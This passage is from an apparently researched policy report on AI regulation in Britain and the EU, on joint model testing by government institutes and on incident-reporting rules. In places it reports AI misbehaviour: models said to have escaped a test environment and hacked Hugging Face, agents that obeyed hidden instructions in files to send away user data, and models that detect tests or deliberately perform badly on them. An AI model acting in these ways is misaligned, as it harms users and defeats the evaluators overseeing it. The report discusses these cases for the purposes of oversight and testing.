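Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, soon faced calls from Parliament to legislate. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) set out a law much broader than the 2024 plan and closer to the EU's. It would ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for others, and create a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions. The committee also noted that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power and depends on developers' cooperation. Nine days later, Narayan (2026) wrote in reply to a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

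That second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including no power to require access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The government answered the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, campaign groups complained that no reply had appeared, so they seem to have missed it.

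When MPs asked Burnham on 30 November whether there would be an AI bill, he indicated, in Business Quarter's paraphrase, that common international principles should come before further national legislation. The official statement of the same day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention an AI bill. It proposes four "guardrails": human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Britain hopes the G20 countries will agree to them in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". In the transcript published by the committee chair Liam Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister says shared guardrails would mean "we are all talking the same language".

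The Guardian's sources said in 2025 that ministers were waiting because the American government opposed regulation, whereas Burnham wants governments to agree on regulation first. In both cases, the date of a British law depends on what other countries do. Burnham is aiming for agreement in November 2027, nearly three years after ministers first meant to publish a bill, and has set no timetable for legislation after that. Burnham also accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit because AI is advancing so quickly, which is hard to reconcile with agreeing on principles first.

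Britain may get some testing powers sooner through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which the government proposed a new clause in October 2026. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith's article is an opinion piece against the clause and may describe the broadest reading of it, and Burnham has conceded that the bill does not fully deal with AI. Even so, the clause would give ministers part of what they planned in 2024, without an international agreement.

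### Why the EU moved its high-risk deadlines

In July 2025 large technology companies were pressing the European Commission to delay the AI Act. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no stop the clock," and also ruled out a grace period or a pause. Lewis Silkin (2025) took this as a sign that the Brussels effect was still at work and that governments were converging on more interventionist rules.

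The refusal to delay held for general-purpose models, whose developers came under the Act on 2 August 2025 as planned. For high-risk systems, it lasted about four months. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

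| Duties under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk AI in listed uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

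The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Without them, companies would have had to meet general requirements on matters such as data quality before anyone had specified how. The Commission's original proposal therefore tied the start of the duties to its decision that standards or other guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states preferred certainty and made those dates fixed.

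Competitiveness also mattered. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to simplify rules and cut costs for European companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. The two explanations are compatible, because companies usually spend more on compliance when they have to guess what a law requires.

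It is harder to say how much foreign pressure contributed. Vance had criticised European regulation in public, and some of the companies that wanted a delay were surely American. But the EU left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers. This suggests that placating Washington was not its main aim, though American pressure might still have made a delay easier to agree on.

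The Omnibus adjusted EU law to the timetable of the EU's own standards bodies. It doesn't count as synchronisation on any of these explanations, and its new dates match neither South Korea's act nor the American state laws.

### Duties that started on time

The EU did not delay any of the duties on general-purpose models, including evaluation and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office can now enforce these duties.

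Enforcement has been slow even where the dates did not move. Uuk reports that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit and is still building the technical knowledge it needs. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the AI Office could act on this, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. Two laws with the same start date can therefore begin to affect companies at different times.

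The EU's position on possible new rules is closer to Britain's. Von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not decided by late September 2026 whether to regulate AI more strictly, because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of doing so if other countries did not follow.

### Whether other countries followed the EU's dates

A later date elsewhere does not by itself show that a government chose to follow the EU. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have to adopt the Act, so if they apply the new deadlines, they won't be synchronising by choice.

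South Korea also gave companies more time by promising a grace period of at least a year on fines under its AI Basic Act. The act took effect in January 2026, six months before the Omnibus did, so the Omnibus as enacted can't have prompted the grace period. Korean officials may have been watching the Commission's proposal, but governments often enforce new laws leniently in the first year. Establishing a link would require a statement or a drafting document from the South Korean government.

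The other delays have domestic explanations, such as the elections in Brazil. Britain first postponed its AI bill more than a year before the Omnibus, when the Commission was still insisting on its original dates.

### How waiting hands over the date

Suppose three governments would be ready to introduce a testing duty in 2027, 2028 and 2031. The first duty starts in 2027 if each acts when it is ready, but not until 2031 if each waits for the other two. Waiting spares the first country's companies four years of costs that some rivals don't bear, but leaves every country without the duty for those four years. Adding a fourth government can only delay the start or leave it unchanged, and if any of the governments never intends to act, the duty never starts.

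The G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, which is a serious problem for Burnham's plan. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes the British proposal as a push for global rules that Trump rejects. If a British law has to wait for the G20, the United States could delay it indefinitely, even though it has no particular objection to British law.

A government can delay alignment without being hostile to it. In 2025 Britain was reportedly waiting for a US administration that had not said what federal rules it wanted, if any. A country that waits without naming a partner or a final date cannot tell whether the wait has failed.

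### Is it reasonable to wait?

The best argument for waiting is that Britain alone has little power over frontier developers. The business committee notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. If only Britain demanded tests, a developer could release its model there later or not at all, and British companies would lose access to tools that their competitors had. They would also lose a defence against hackers, since AI is increasingly useful for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

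Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures don't support the case for waiting as much as Smith suggests. Britain's rate was 7% even though it had no AI act, so not having one didn't guarantee prompt access. The EU's rate is only four percentage points higher, and its privacy and competition laws may account for part of the difference.

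Waiting also preserves the AI Security Institute's relationship with developers, which has worked quite well. Developers already voluntarily let the institute test models before release, and a badly drafted legal duty could lead them to do only what the law requires. If Parliament waits for international principles, it might also avoid passing a law and then having to rewrite it to match other countries' laws.

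Critics reply that cooperation lasts only as long as the companies want it to. The business committee warns that cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A government would most need legal powers in those cases. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, said protections were needed now, before the risks became reality.

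Governments can also pass their own laws while negotiating an international agreement. The business committee recommends national legislation and an international convention as parts of a single strategy. The EU is already taking this approach. According to Uuk, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking a global agreement on AI security despite American resistance, while continuing to enforce the AI Act.

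Britain has held off on requiring prior approval of new models, incident reporting or testing, but waiting makes more sense for some of these duties than for others. If Britain alone required prior approval, companies could easily skip its medium-sized market. Incident reporting would not carry that risk, since developers must already report to the EU and California, and Britain could copy one of their definitions. The risk from a testing duty like the one planned in 2024 falls somewhere between the two, but nine companies had already agreed to the substance of that duty.

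For duties that do need partners, a government could pass the law now and have it take effect when those partners adopt matching rules, or on a fixed date if they don't. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus handled late standards in much the same way. The fixed date limits how long the slowest partner can delay the law, but the country that sets it must be prepared to go ahead alone.

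## Technical standards and joint testing of models

If Britain had passed the testing bill that ministers planned in 2024, its AI Security Institute would still have had to decide how to test each model and which results were bad enough to act on. Governments have not agreed on either. Two countries with the same testing duty could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because their evaluators gave it different tasks or tools, or scored its answers differently.

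Governments have tried to narrow such differences by mapping their guidance documents onto one another and commissioning formal standards. Since 2024, some have also tested models together. The joint tests have no legal force, but they give the best evidence of what a shared capability threshold would require.

### Crosswalks between guidance documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing kit. A company uses it to run technical tests on its AI system and work through a list of process checks, grouped under 11 principles such as safety and accountability.

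In October 2023 Singapore and the United States published a crosswalk between Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and the American AI Risk Management Framework. It lists the AI Verify checks relevant to each category in the American framework. For example, it matches GOVERN 2, which calls for trained staff with clear responsibility for AI risks, with checks on security, data governance, accountability and human oversight (NIST, 2023).

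Japan's institute and NIST went a step further in NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, from September 2024, which also compares what the two countries' documents recommend. This is one of its 39 topics:

| Topic | NIST framework | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Govern 4.1, Manage 4.1, Measure 2.7 | One passage for AI providers and one for business users | Both treat such attacks as a risk. NIST also suggests red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. |

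This row shows a Japanese supplier that an American customer who uses NIST's framework may ask for red teaming, and that the rest of the supplier's paperwork on attacks will probably be enough. This is the main benefit of a crosswalk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes Singapore's crosswalk as a way to cut the cost of meeting several sets of requirements.

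The matches are often loose. In the crosswalk that NIST (2025) published for generative AI, one Singaporean check, Accountability 9.1.1, corresponds to more than ten American items. A company that has completed that check may not have done everything recommended in those items. For 33 of the 39 topics in the Japanese crosswalk, including safety and AI incidents, the only comparison is "No differences noted", with a footnote saying that differences may still exist.

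The 2023 crosswalk also leaves out AI Verify's technical tests, because NIST's framework has no testing kit to match them with. AI Verify itself has no pass mark. The two governments have therefore matched the questions a company should ask about its system without setting a shared standard for acceptable answers.

A crosswalk doesn't oblige anyone to accept another body's judgment. If a company does well on AI Verify, NIST doesn't have to treat it as having followed the American framework, and no regulator in either country has to exempt it from a check. NIST states on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean it endorses the other framework. An equivalence clause in a statute is much stronger, because a developer can rely on it against the state. Crosswalks are still useful to legislators who want to match a foreign rule, because they make it easy to see where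 two texts differ.

### International standards and Europe's own

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides AI governance into five layers: laws, standards, test procedures, testing tools and certification. Standards turn a law's general aims into specific requirements, and test procedures specify how to check each requirement. Governments can agree on one layer without agreeing on the next.

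Agarwal and Nene call ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, the first management-system standard for AI. An auditor can certify that a company has policies, responsibilities and reviews for its AI work, but the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so two certified developers could accept very different levels of risk. Singapore has mapped AI Verify to the standard, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* quotes the chair of the international committee on AI standards praising the mapping as practical support for global harmonisation.

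The EU gives some standards legal force. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Experts draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption applies only once it does.

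CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard word for word, as they did with one on AI terminology, but an adopted text gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act unless the Commission also cites it. ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit for the Act's rules on quality management because it helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses the harm a particular product could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European committee therefore drafted a separate standard that fits the Act better, but a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have more work to do in Europe than elsewhere.

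The Commission made its request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Negotiators didn't agree on the Act itself until December 2023, so the experts began writing standards for requirements that could still change. Most are volunteers, and they need broad agreement among many national bodies. Standards for machinery or toys were also little help with fundamental rights. The experts missed the deadline, and the Commission made the delay its main argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

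This work would not have produced a test for frontier models, because the request covered only high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard for those models exists. For now, government evaluators are producing the closest thing to an international standard for testing them.

### The network of national institutes

Government institutes that evaluate AI formed an international network in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has several leading AI developers, is not a member.

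The members first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain took over as coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", which probably makes membership easier for governments that dislike regulation. The American institute, CAISI, is part of NIST. In a statement on the network, NIST (2026) said CAISI would keep advocating for US interests and for "gold-standard measurement science".

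Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published joint testing exercises. The third had two separate parts.

| Exercise | Tasks | Models | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, use of several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
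| Multilingual test, 2025 | Harmful requests to a chatbot in ten languages | Two open-weight models | Singapore |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, 2025 | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | One closed and one open-weight model | Singapore, with extra runs by France and South Korea |
| Agents: hacking, 2025 | 119 security puzzles | Two open-weight models | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia |

The pilot was largely practice in working together. In the second exercise, the institutes translated test prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists every member except the United States among the participants. The United States was also absent from the third exercise.

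### An agent's score depends on who marks it

In the third exercise, the institutes tested models as agents, which can use tools such as email and web search to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the part on fraud and leaks, some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password.

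The agent passed a task if it behaved safely. The larger, closed model passed about 46% of tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open model averaged 23%. The best pass rates in the earlier chatbot exercise were about 99%. Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models and topics, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out when it has tools.

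Human annotators marked the agents' work, and two other AI models marked it separately. The better of these judge models disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. At 36%, about 56 of the 156 tasks could change between pass and fail depending on who marks them. The judge models were usually more lenient than the humans. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partial compliance, but the judge models sometimes passed it because it hadn't finished.

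The human annotators also differed on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A government that cares most about privacy and one that cares most about useful medical software could reasonably give different answers, and better measurement wouldn't resolve that difference.

Agents' limited competence also affected the safety scores. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks, and in some scenarios a technical failure counted as a fail. A few agents also detected that the environment was simulated. One produced a false identity and then advised the user to employ "such simulations responsibly and ethically". If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its score is a poor predictor of how it will behave with customers.

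### Hacking tests and the choice of benchmark

The hacking part measured ability instead of safe behaviour, so it is closer to the kind of test needed for a capability threshold. In each puzzle, the agent had to find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve hidden text. Evaluators used 40 professional-level puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. The three institutes that ran the models first agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and access to two programming tools, and then changed one setting at a time.

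The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else. One model solved over half of the InterCode puzzles with a budget of 125,000 tokens, but neither model solved much more than 5% of Cybench with 150,000. A government might therefore judge either model a capable hacker if it tested only with InterCode, or harmless if it tested only with Cybench.

Most other settings mattered less than the evaluators had expected. They found no significant effect from rewording the instructions or from removing a single tool. Doubling the token limit barely helped the model that kept running out of tokens, because that model used them on approaches that didn't work. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

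Prompts and tools may still matter. When the evaluators removed one of the two programming tools, the agent could do much of the same work with the other. They also tested only two models, both weak on the harder puzzles. A more capable model might gain a lot from better tools or a larger budget.

The number of attempts can matter a great deal. In ten attempts at the same InterCode puzzle, the models often succeeded on some and failed on others. This happened on 57% of the puzzles for one model and 49% for the other. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

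1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is about 89%. If a threshold is set at 50%, a model with a 20% chance on every puzzle is far below it when evaluators score single attempts and far above it when they count the best of ten. Counting the best of ten is more realistic for a hacker who can try again, but less suitable for attacks where the first failure would alert the victim.

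### What a common capability threshold would need

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The joint tests suggest that a threshold would mean the same thing in two jurisdictions only if evaluators in both used the same tasks. A rule that refers to "expert-level hacking" without naming a test would let one country use a test like Cybench and another use one like InterCode.

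Using the same prompts and tools is also desirable, up to a point. The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), recommends that evaluators always score different models in the same way, but not that they always prompt them identically. A model's poor response to one prompt is weak evidence of what it could do for a user who knew how to ask. For a danger threshold, it would make more sense to fix the effort that evaluators must put into getting the best performance from each model, such as the hours of expert time and the token budget.

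Institutes need to agree on scoring at least as much as on tasks. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. To share a threshold, institutes would also need to write rules for borderline cases before anyone sees the results, because those that mark partial compliance differently will get different scores from identical transcripts.

A pass mark has to include the number of attempts and the margin of error. If the mark is 50% and a model scores 48%, give or take six points, the rule must specify whether the developer needs to add safeguards. Scientists can calculate the margin, but legislators or regulators have to decide how much risk to accept. NAAIMES left the interpretation of results out of its guide.

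The last requirement is to keep test questions secure. The tests that matter most for catastrophic risk involve weapons or serious cyberattacks, and a good question about making a pathogen can itself be dangerous information. Developers may also train models on leaked questions, even by accident, which would inflate future scores. Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods and "selective disclosure" of dangerous material, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

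One institute could hold a test and run it for the others, which would avoid exchanging dangerous questions, but the other countries would have to trust its results. Adan and colleagues show that the exercises already work a little like this, since the institutes that led each one also ran the models. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated material into Kiswahili and helped to analyse the hacking results, but the published record does not show that it ran a model. A country in Kenya's position that adopted a shared threshold would rely on Britain or Singapore to say when a model had crossed it.

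Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give a country authority over it, and that access to infrastructure should come with control over priorities, methods and publication. This matters for law as well as fairness, because a regulator who imposes duties based on a foreign test must be able to defend that test in court, which is hard without seeing the questions or being able to repeat it.

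### Who sets capability thresholds now

Current laws leave capability thresholds to developers. California requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have copied this requirement. None of the three acts specifies a test or a cutoff score. One company could add safeguards when its model scores 60% on a set of biology questions, and another could wait until an experiment shows that its model helps beginners with laboratory work. Both would comply if they published these rules and followed them.

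Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer also chooses the thresholds, but with more constraints. Companies that sign the Code must describe levels of risk in terms of measurable abilities, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. They must also justify the point at which they would consider a risk unacceptable. As NAAIMES notes, their evaluations must be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. In most cases, the companies also need independent evaluators.

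| | US state laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Large developer | Developer that signs the Code |
| Named test or pass mark | None | None |
| Quality rules for evaluations | Developer describes its own approach | Validity and reproducibility |
| Who reviews the threshold | Nobody has a specific duty to approve it; Illinois's auditors check compliance from 2028 | AI Office sees the framework and a report on each model |
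| Possible response | Attorney general can sue if the developer breaks its framework | AI Office can ask questions, evaluate the model and require changes under the Act |

The AI Office sees several companies' thresholds side by side, and the evidence for them, though it doesn't set a common threshold either. If one company's limit for help with biological weapons is far looser than the others', officials can ask it to explain. Over time this could produce a common minimum without new legislation. Progress will depend on the Office's small safety staff, who would need to run or commission their own tests to know whether two companies' scores are comparable.

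The American states could use the AI Office's work without copying European law, because their acts already require developers to describe how they use international standards and industry best practice. If NAAIMES published a protocol for a particular danger, developers would have to consider it in their frameworks, though they could explain why they had chosen something else.

### Whether to agree on tests first

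Many evaluators would prefer to agree on how to measure models before they agree on thresholds, and they have good scientific grounds. The third exercise showed that a score depends heavily on the benchmark and on how answers are marked, so a shared pass mark on different tests would not set the same standard. Measurement is also easier to agree on politically, because governments that disagree about acceptable risk can still use the same evidence. The United States, for example, takes part in the network while its president opposes robust regulation.

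UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported in February 2026 that members agreed on the need for clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks and estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

Some experts outside the network also want comparable tests. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped to write the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends coordinated evaluations that produce comparable evidence. The paper suggests that some Chinese experts want much the same thing as NAAIMES, though it doesn't represent the Chinese government's position. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it also recommends setting capability thresholds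 before deployment, which is difficult if the science of measurement must be finished first.

The strongest objection to starting with measurement is that tests go out of date faster than governments can agree on them. The network needed about 20 months to produce its first guide, which covers automated tests, mostly of what models know or can answer. It leaves for later red teaming, agents and studies of how much a model helps human users. NAAIMES warns about saturated tests, on which the best models all score so highly that the results no longer separate them. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of NIST's draft guidance, automated benchmarks work best on tasks that are stable over time. Dangerous abilities are not very stable, and developers might release several generations of models before ten governments approve a hacking test.

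Saturation is a serious problem, but less so for safety thresholds than for rankings. A saturated test can't show which of two models is the better hacker, but failing it can still show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Suppose a country requires harder tests for any model that scores above 50% on an old benchmark. As models improve, more of them will exceed 50%, so the country will do further testing on too many models rather than too few, which is a much better error than missing a dangerous one.

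Tests can also become outdated in two more worrying ways. Evaluators may fail to bring out a new model's full capabilities because their tools were built for an older one, and a model may recognise a familiar test and deliberately perform badly. Both problems make a model look safer than it is. A shared protocol would therefore need to have its tools updated regularly, as well as its questions, and evaluators would have to read transcripts instead of relying on scores.

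Governments can also convert a threshold from one test to the next by running both tests on the same reference models. If a model scores 40% on the old test and 15% on a harder new one, a threshold of 40% becomes roughly 15% on the new test. Two or three more reference models would make the conversion more reliable. This method works only if both tests measure the same ability, so it could work for two sets of hacking puzzles but not for a biology quiz and a laboratory study.

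The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents frontier developers, wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to develop "in parallel to longer-term standards". Its members have an interest in flexible rules, but the advice is sound. Legislators who wait for settled measurement methods would probably wait indefinitely, and a percentage pass mark written into a statute today would soon be wrong. They could instead define the danger in law, for example as giving a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. Regulators could then name the current test and pass mark in a document they review every six months.

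Such a rule would still need someone to maintain the test. NAAIMES is the obvious candidate, although it has no legal powers, does not include China and has so far published no pass marks. Its members could start with hacking tests, because they have already run the same puzzles in three institutes and can check most answers automatically. Tests for biological weapons would be much harder, because few institutes can safely hold the questions and a realistic test may need human volunteers.

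## Incident reporting rules in the EU, the US states and beyond

Even careful tests can miss failures that appear only when people use a model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, mention unexpected uses, deliberate attacks and behaviour that emerges only after release. The EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws therefore require developers to report serious incidents. The state laws differ from one another mainly in their reporting deadlines, but they differ from the EU's rules in which events developers must report, and that difference is much harder to fix.

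### The duties side by side

The EU's AI Act contains two incident reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the Commission's AI Office. Schwab and colleagues note that Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it.

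The table's entries for the Code come from its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The state entries come from the reporting section of SB 53 on CounselStack, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), and the engrossed text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly.

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, systemic-risk models (Article 55 and Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
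|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Any frontier developer | Same | Same |
| To whom | National authorities | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Trigger | "Serious incident": four types of harm | Same, but the Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incident": four kinds of event | Same | Same |
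| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Same under the Code, plus 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Clock starts | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | When the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief |
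| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Same | Exempt from public records law; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | Same, from 2029 |

When the clock starts can matter as much as how long the deadline is. Suppose a developer notices odd activity on day 0, has good reason to suspect a critical safety incident on day 2, and confirms it on day 12. In New York and Illinois, a report would be due by day 5. In California, where the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, the developer could argue that it has until day 27. The reports could therefore arrive 22 days apart, although the deadlines differ by only 12 days. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the clock, so a report on a serious cybersecurity breach would be due by day 7.

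New York's legislators chose this difference knowingly. According to Route Fifty, Governor Hochul's proposal would have required a report only when an incident had definitely happened, as in California.

The regimes also differ in what happens after the first report. In the three states, a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. Under the Code, a company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The first report covers seven items, including the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, but an analysis of the root cause can come later. This seems sensible, because a company can rarely explain an accident properly within a few days.

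New York could add something similar without a new statute. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lists "post-critical safety incident information" among the things the state's new office may require by rule.

### Which events count

The EU defines a serious incident by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
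- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The states look at what happened to the model, or what the model did, as well as the result. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft or tampering, that results in death or bodily injury
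- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If someone steals a frontier model's weights but has not yet used them, a company that signed the Code has five days to tell the AI Office. No US state requires a report until the theft results in death or injury. Conversely, if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring but harms nobody, the states may require a report, even though the EU's definition does not clearly cover the incident.

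*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the two definitions and finds California's numbers clear but too high for many real accidents. A data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both thresholds, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. The EU's terms could cover the breach, but they are hard to apply. To know whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to list those obligations, work out what infringes each one, and look for signs of infringement in its own data.

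California's thresholds are less of an obstacle than they seem, because they apply only through the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that loses control of a model must report if even one person suffers a bodily injury. The difference in the types of harm covered is a larger problem, because the Code expressly includes harm to mental health, while California's "bodily injury" does not cover psychological harm on an ordinary reading.

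Gomez and colleagues slightly overstate how broadly California's SB 53 covers stolen model weights, because they quote the definition from its whistleblower provisions instead of the narrower one that governs reports to the state.

One suggested compromise is based on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report serious computer failures. Its reporting thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. A company can check these thresholds quickly, but they would need adapting for AI because a developer often doesn't know how many people an incident has harmed.

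### Near misses, small incidents and lasting damage

Gomez and colleagues also developed a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. When they applied it to ten cases, five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower level of alert, and three required no response. They classified the cases themselves, and others might have classified some differently. Ten cases can show that a gap exists, but not how common it is.

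The first gap is that no binding AI framework requires companies to report near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. For example, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. Little harm followed, but criminals could have done far more with the same access. The Code calls for data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident. Aviation authorities have to investigate near misses, under rules meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

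Reporting rules also miss small harms that add up. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of real people an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and the whole pattern at 4 or 5. Elsewhere they write that the pattern didn't reach 4 in any single category of harm, so the scale probably needs revision too. DORA makes financial firms combine related incidents with the same root cause. The Code lets companies put several similar incidents into one report, but each must be serious on its own.

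Some harms are continuous, with no start or end to report. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If OpenAI had to treat this as an incident, it would have to report continuously. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers instead monitor the rate and report unusual increases. This is a good idea in principle, but OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure such harms differently, so regulators would first need to agree on what to count.

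Irreversible harm gets little special treatment either. The EU's definition requires a disruption of critical infrastructure to be irreversible as well as serious. An AI failure that shut down a power grid for a week might not meet this test if engineers then restored the supply, though it could still count because of any deaths or damage it caused. Irreversibility plays no part in the state rules. The theft of model weights is the clearest example of why it should, because nobody can recall every copy afterwards.

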